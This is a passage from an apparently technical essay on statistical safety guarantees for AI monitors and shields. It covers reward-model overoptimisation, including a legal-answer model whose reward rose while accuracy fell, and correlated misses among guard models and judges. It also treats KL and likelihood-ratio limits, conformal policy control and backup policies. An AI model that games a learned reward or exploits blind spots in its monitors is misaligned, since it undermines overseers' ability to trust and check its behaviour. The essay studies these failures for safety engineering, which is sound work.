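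In Pong, the classifier apparently made no mistakes for an agent to find. The researchers also tested it on agents with other designs, and even on one that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and it blocked every attempt to enter. The zone is a fixed strip of the screen, so the danger looks much the same whatever the agent does. Training can select for behaviour that exploits mistakes only if the classifier makes them and the agent is rewarded for them. A very simple definition of danger can eliminate the mistakes, but few dangers in a warehouse, and even fewer in a conversation, are that simple to define.

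### When training maximises a learned score

With language models, the learned score is often the very thing that training maximises. A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows what can go wrong. A model has three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Frequency | True quality | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
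| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score looks good on ordinary answers because it ranks A above B and C rarely appears. A random answer has an average quality of 0.74. If a developer draws 4 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the average quality rises to 0.84, because A usually wins. It falls to 0.76 with 16 draws, and to 0.47 with 100, because C is then almost always among the candidates. The learned score of the chosen answer rises throughout.

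Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in real language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the human and supplied the "true" score. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised language models against those. They measured how far each policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original. For the method that keeps the best of n answers, the true score followed

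> d(α − βd),

where α describes the initial gain and β the damage from over-optimisation. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted this formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d). Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

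A learned score can be wrong without causing this damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score changes no ranking, so choosing by the shifted score is as good as choosing by the true one. What matters is whether the error is largest on the answers that optimisation favours. The paper also notes that not every imperfect score produces a rise followed by a fall. (For a safety test with a fixed threshold, such as the one in HC-RLHF, a constant shift can still be disastrous.)

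Recent models show the same problem. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained with a learned reward to answer legal questions. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

Much of the damage came between steps 15 and 45 of 476, when accuracy on a smaller test set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% while the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. Training software often logs this divergence per token, so the divergence for a whole answer may have been hundreds of times larger. Still, a developer who watched only the reward and the logged divergence would have seen no reason to stop.

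These experiments show that a score's accuracy on the original policy's answers is weak evidence about its accuracy after training. For a cost model, the equivalent failure would be a growing share of harmful answers with low scores. The experiments measure average quality, not the rate of undetected danger, so they don't give a value for u or k.

### Testing again on the new policy's cases

One could measure the monitor again on cases from the new policy, or retrain it on them. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much retraining helps. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. A model of the same strength as the one being trained graded the work, and a stronger model stood in for a human expert. When the grader was not retrained, the scores given by the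 stronger model rose at first and then fell within a few hundred training steps.

The table gives the improvement in the expert's scores as a share of what training directly on those scores achieved:

| Grader | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated, training stopped before quality fell | 8% | 39% |
| Updated by changing its instructions | up to 35% | up to 35% |
| Retrained on the expert's latest assessments | 80% to 100% | 100% |

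Retraining worked very well and took 3 to 20 times fewer expert assessments than direct training. Changing the grader's instructions was less successful. After the policy had trained against the first grader, a grader with new instructions generally agreed with the expert less than the original had at the start. Ye and Benton also found that over-optimisation was difficult to reverse, so the timing of an update matters. The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

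If engineers improve the monitor, a safety guarantee also requires a new upper limit on its miss rate, measured on fresh cases. Any further training of the policy makes that limit out of date too. Engineers could instead freeze the policy after the last test, but then it couldn't learn during use.

Collecting the cases also takes longer as the agent improves. In the Pong experiment, the untrained agent tried to enter the forbidden zone about once in 166 frames, and a person needed roughly four hours to collect 120 examples. Once the agent had learned to stay away, it tried about once in 100,000 frames. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting 120 examples would then have taken 110 days. At that rate, one person would have to watch continuously for about 150 years to collect the 60,000 dangerous cases that the warehouse robot's monitor needs.

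### Limiting how far the policy may move

Developers can also keep the new policy close to the one they tested. In language model training, the usual method is to limit or penalise the KL divergence from the original policy, but a KL limit still allows large changes in the probability of rare events. If the divergence is at most 0.01 nats per decision, a probability of 0.0002 can rise to about 0.0046, 23 times its original value. At 1 nat, it can rise to 0.17.

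Gao, Schulman and Hilton likewise warn that a small but well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. In their experiments, penalising the divergence had the same effect on true quality as stopping the training earlier. Reinforcement learning also produced far more divergence than choosing the best of n answers, so a limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

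How large should the budget be? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the amount of data behind the learned score. In their model, true quality varies between answers with standard deviation σ, and people have compared M pairs of answers. A policy with KL divergence at most K can then improve on the original by at most

> σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

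where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this limit, but it can still exploit errors in the score. With 300,000 comparisons, that point comes at about 13 nats if p = 1 and 6 nats if p is one in a thousand.

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable quality grew about as slowly as the formula predicts. The logarithm of M fitted almost as well as the square root of that logarithm, and in some cases slightly better, so the results support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. The main limitation for safety is that the theorem caps the good the optimisation can do but not the harm, even for a policy that stays within the recommended budget.

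### Conformal policy control

A cap on the likelihood ratio is stricter than a KL limit. If no action may become more than a certain number of times as likely, no rare action can be an exception, and the cap supplies the k in the transfer bound directly. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose the cap from data. Their method needs a safe policy whose average risk is at most α, a record of that policy's actions and their actual outcomes, and a newly optimised policy that nobody has tried yet. In its simplest form, it works like this:

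1. For a given cap β, the method builds a compromise policy. It compares the new policy's probability for each action with β times the safe policy's probability, takes the smaller of the two, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
2. It estimates the compromise policy's risk from the safe policy's record. An action that the compromise makes three times as likely counts three times as much.
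3. It adds a term for the next, unseen action, which it assumes will have the worst possible outcome.
4. It starts with a β so small that the compromise is identical to the safe policy, and raises β until the estimated risk exceeds α. It then uses the last β that passed.

Suppose the robot's safe policy takes a fast route 1% of the time and a slow one 99% of the time, while the new policy takes each half the time. With β = 5, the smaller values are 5% for the fast route (5 × 1%) and 50% for the slow one. After rescaling, the compromise takes the fast route 9.1% of the time, so k is 9.1 rather than 5.

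Step 2 uses more information than the transfer bound does. If the fast route was never dangerous in the record, the estimated risk stays low even when that route becomes nine times as likely. The search in step 4 stops at the first β that fails, even if a larger one would pass. A developer who instead estimated the risk of many policies and picked the boldest that looked safe would tend to select one whose risk the data happened to understate.

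The theorem limits the average loss to

> α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when the calculation replaces one recorded case with another. For B = 1, α = 20% and ε = 1%, the limit is 20.8%. For the robot's α of 0.02% per decision, the same ε would add a full percentage point, or 50 times the permitted risk. Prinster and colleagues give no value of ε with their results. The theorem also requires exact weights for the recorded cases, which are too expensive to compute, so the software approximates them.

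They tested a related method, which filters claims, on medical questions, and the full method on two other tasks. The filter kept the share of false claims at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as competing methods. In one of the other tasks, a program chose which data points to learn from, some of which were off limits. The full method held violations to the 20% target on three datasets and sometimes produced a more accurate model than unrestricted choice did. In the other task, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulation of molecule design. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. When the method allowed a violation rate somewhat above 60%, the model found slightly better sequences than it did without the method, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

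These results are encouraging, but they were obtained at risk levels too high for any robot. Lower levels require much more data because of the worst-case term in step 3. To allow a k of 10 at a risk of 0.02% per decision, the engineers would need about 50,000 recorded decisions, even if none had led to a collision. The record must also contain the true outcomes. If a learned monitor labels the outcomes instead, the unsafe actions it misses are counted as safe, and the method underestimates the risk.

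The guarantee is an average over situations, and it assumes that their mix stays the same. That is reasonable for a system that answers unrelated questions, but a robot's action determines its next state. To apply the method, its engineers could treat a whole run as a single action, but small changes in the probability of each decision would then multiply. If each action becomes up to 1.1 times as likely and a run has 100 decisions, k can reach the 14,000 calculated earlier, and supporting a 2% limit on the risk per run could require nearly 700,000 recorded runs without a collision. About 150 collision-free runs of the new policy would support the same limit with 95% confidence, but they would expose people to an untested policy, which the method is designed to avoid.

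## Do a second monitor and a safe fallback strengthen the guarantee?

To keep its bound at 1% over 10,000 decisions, the warehouse robot needs a miss rate of 0.005%, which takes about 60,000 dangerous test cases to establish. Adding a second monitor might require less testing, but the usual calculation assumes that the monitors fail independently. If two monitors each miss 1% of dangerous proposals independently, and the shield blocks whatever either of them flags, together they miss 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same argument for safety techniques in general: if one fails with probability 0.01, several independent ones (five, judging by the arithmetic) all fail together with probability 0.0000000001. The paper then examines whether the techniques used in AI safety share failure modes. If they do, multiplying the probabilities gives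 the wrong answer.

### What two monitors miss together

The pair misses a dangerous proposal only if the first monitor misses it and the second then misses it too. So, exactly,

> joint miss rate = m₁ × s,

where m₁ is the first monitor's miss rate and s is the share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses. The popular argument replaces s with the second monitor's miss rate on all dangerous cases. But the cases that fooled the first monitor may be unusually hard. For m₁ = 1% and a policy that makes dangerous proposals in 2% of decisions, the union bound gives:

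| Share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses | Joint miss rate | Bound over 100 decisions | Bound over 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 2% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 60% |
| 100% | 1% | 2% | 200% (vacuous) |

All three rows are compatible with two monitors that each miss 1% of dangerous cases overall, but in the last row the second monitor adds nothing.

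Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same quantity in terms of the correlation ρ between the two monitors' misses:

> joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

When both miss rates are 1%, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.0099ρ. A correlation of 0.02, which few researchers would think worth reporting, therefore roughly triples the joint miss rate. A correlation of 0.29 corresponds to the 30% row.

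Engineers can measure the joint miss rate by running both monitors on the same dangerous cases and counting those that both miss. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is at most 0.01%, they need 30,000 cases without a joint miss, as many as they would need to show the same rate for a single monitor. Testing the second monitor only on the first one's misses doesn't help. To show that s is at most 1%, the second monitor would have to catch all of 299 such misses, and the first monitor produces only one per 100 dangerous cases, so collecting them would take about 29,900 cases. A second monitor may well make the robot safer, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed for the proof unless there is some other reason to believe that the two monitors' misses are independent.

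### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers have faced this problem too. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task, and the system follows the majority. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 programs, nine by students at the University of Virginia and 18 by students at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

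Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than that average. The last row of the table above shows two programs, written by programmers at universities on opposite sides of the country. The one from Virginia failed 323 times, and the one from Irvine failed 936 times, including all 323 of those cases. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail together about 0.3 times in a million.

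Several students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson rejected the calculation that assumes independence, but they cautioned that their result concerned a single application and that several versions might still be more reliable than one.

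Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why independent work doesn't produce independent failures. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two programs chosen independently both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs,

> P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ.

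The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so any variation in difficulty makes the joint failure rate higher than the product of the individual failure rates.

Suppose one in 30 of the robot's dangerous cases occurs in poor light, where each monitor misses 30% of them, and neither monitor misses any in good light. Each monitor then misses 1% of dangerous cases overall. Even if their misses in poor light are independent, the two monitors miss the same 9% of poor-light cases, or 0.3% of all dangerous cases. That is 30 times the 0.01% given by multiplying their overall miss rates, although neither monitor affects the other.

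A good second monitor would tend to miss different cases from the first. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions developed by deliberately different methods. The covariance of the two difficulties then replaces the variance in the formula, and covariance can be negative. If the camera monitor misses people only in poor light, and a laser monitor misses only glass partitions in good light, they never miss the same case, and the joint miss rate is zero. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that safety-critical systems in industry with diverse software had no known catastrophic failures due to software design, but that there was too little evidence to tell how much the diversity had contributed.

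### A case where multiplying is justified

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming independent failures. One of their examples is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, where either of two channels can shut the reactor down. Channel A has about 100,000 lines of code and presumably contains faults. Channel B is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", meaning that it might never fail however long it runs. Their bound for a randomly chosen demand (an occasion when the reactor must shut down) is

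> P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B,

where p_A is the probability that A fails on the demand and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect.

The proof assumes the worst case of dependence, in which B, if it has any fault, fails every time A does. The system can then fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect was fixed when engineers built it and is the same for every demand. Once p_A is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that A fails on this particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. Difficult demands don't invalidate this multiplication, as they do for two fallible channels, because B's perfection doesn't vary with the demand.

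People who assess the system don't know p_A and p_B, and a misunderstanding of the safety requirements could make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby therefore reserve a probability C for faults common to both channels:

> P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates in the absence of common faults. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the result is about 2 in 100,000. Half of it comes from C, and better channels can't reduce that half.

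The product p_A × p_B bounds the average failure probability per demand across such systems, but it is easy to misread as the failure rate of each one. If p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 10⁻², then about one system in 100 has an imperfect channel B and may fail once in 1,000 demands, while the other 99 never fail. Over 10,000 demands, the union bound puts the chance of at least one failure at no more than 10%, but the true limit is 1% because only that share of systems can fail at all.

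A neural network monitor hardly ever qualifies as channel B. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a single failure in testing disproves a claim of perfection, so p_B is 1 for any monitor with a known miss, and the bound is no better than for channel A alone. The robot's engineers could instead write a short program that stops the robot whenever a laser scanner detects anything within braking distance, and prove that the program is correct. But the proof would not cover a glass partition that the laser beam passes through. Littlewood and Rushby likewise distinguish between whether a program checks a property perfectly and whether that property matches the danger, which it may do in some cases and not in others.

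### How often language models make the same mistakes

Developers who want a second guard model usually have to choose another language model, often trained on similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they had different developers. The 60% suggests that the models' errors have common causes, but it is not a value for s because it only counts questions that both models got wrong.

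Studies of language models as judges have measured joint error rates. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli converts the average correlation ρ among n judges into an effective number of independent votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.39, nine judges count as 2.2 votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the total above 2.6. People disagree on many of the items, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall from nine votes.

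More accurate judges still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which implies that when one judge was wrong, a second was also wrong about 60% of the time. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority vote was right for 68% of pairs, while the individual judges averaged 71%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge.

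In these panels, a majority can outvote the one judge that noticed the danger. A shield that blocks whatever either monitor flags avoids this problem, so adding a second monitor can never raise the miss rate, but it may lower it only slightly. In Hu's tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss 17%, but the two figures are compatible with anything from 0 to 34.5%. If their misses were as correlated as the errors of the three judges above, the pair would miss about 31%, only slightly less than Llama Guard alone. That correlation may not hold for guard models, but it is no less plausible than zero correlation.

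Developers should compare pairs of monitors by the number of harmful cases that both miss, rather than simply choosing the least correlated partner. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and smaller open-weight ones, compared with 0.44 among frontier judges. But the smaller judges were wrong 34% of the time, and the frontier judges 11%. With these averages, the formula gives a joint error rate of 5.5% for two frontier judges and 4.8% for a mixed pair, a small improvement despite the much lower correlation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the general point that a lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean fewer shared errors, because the overlap also depends on how accurate each model is.

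Safeguards can also interact in practice. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around a small language model. Based on separate measurements, the full set was expected to refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. It also let through more harmful answers than expected wherever the data were precise enough to tell. Some safeguards change the text that later ones receive, so testing each one alone can't predict how the full set will behave. Among safeguards other than the guard model, adjusting for how readily the unprotected model gave each harmful answer removed 71% of the correlation, much as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest.

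### When the backup policy fails

Even if the monitor never misses, the robot needs a backup policy that can avoid a collision after an alarm. So far we have assumed that braking always works. But a robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, needs one metre to stop. If the monitor correctly raises an alarm when the robot is 80 centimetres from a person, the robot can't stop in time.

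Let b be the probability that the backup policy fails after a correct alarm, and b₀ the probability that it fails after a false one. A robot that stops for no reason can still cause an accident, for example if a forklift is close behind. With q, m and f as before,

> collisions per decision ≤ qm + q(1 − m)b + (1 − q)f b₀.

The three terms are missed dangers, correct alarms that the backup policy handles badly, and false alarms that create a new danger. Multiplying their sum by H gives the bound for a run. Because the backup policy can fail, RECREG's theorem also needed a condition on that policy's risk in the initial state.

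Suppose braking fails after 1% of correct alarms and 0.1% of false ones. With a 1% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate, the bound over 100 decisions rises from 2% to 4.5%. Braking failures after correct alarms now add about as much to the bound as misses do. A second monitor that catches 70% of the first one's misses but doubles the false alarms lowers the bound only to 3.6%. Even if the two monitors' misses were independent, the bound would be 3.0%, because adding a monitor doesn't make braking more reliable.

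The false alarm rate, which many of the earlier bounds could ignore, matters as soon as b₀ is above zero. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but interrupts the robot more often, and each interruption relies on the backup policy. With invented rates for three thresholds:

| Alarm threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Interruptions per 100 decisions | Bound over 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
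| High | 5% | 1% | 2.9 | 12.0% |
| Medium | 1% | 5% | 6.9 | 4.5% |
| Low | 0.1% | 30% | 31 | 5.1% |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low cuts misses by a factor of ten but worsens the bound. Each miss avoided prevents 0.99 collisions on average, since braking works 99% of the time, and each additional false alarm causes 0.001. Lowering the threshold therefore helps only if it adds fewer than 990 false alarms per miss avoided, and this change adds about 1,360. If stopping were completely harmless when there is no danger, the low threshold would be the safest, although the robot would stop at nearly a third of its decisions.

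Littlewood and Rushby describe two aircraft incidents that illustrate both sides of this trade-off. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the main instrument displays for a while. This response was dangerous even though the monitor worked as specified.

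In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. An independent monitor could detect low fuel, but another computer ignored its warnings unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms.

Like the miss rate, b and b₀ need to be supported by evidence. To show with 95% confidence that braking fails after at most 1% of correct alarms, engineers need 299 independent emergency stops without a failure, starting from the states in which alarms actually occur. Tests at walking pace on a dry floor provide little evidence about a robot that has learned to take corners fast. Retraining the policy can therefore raise b even if the brakes and the monitor stay the same. The backup policy can also share the monitor's weaknesses. Braking doesn't require a camera, but steering around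 obstacles does. If the backup policy uses the monitor's camera, it may steer around a person and into a glass partition that neither the policy nor the monitor can detect.
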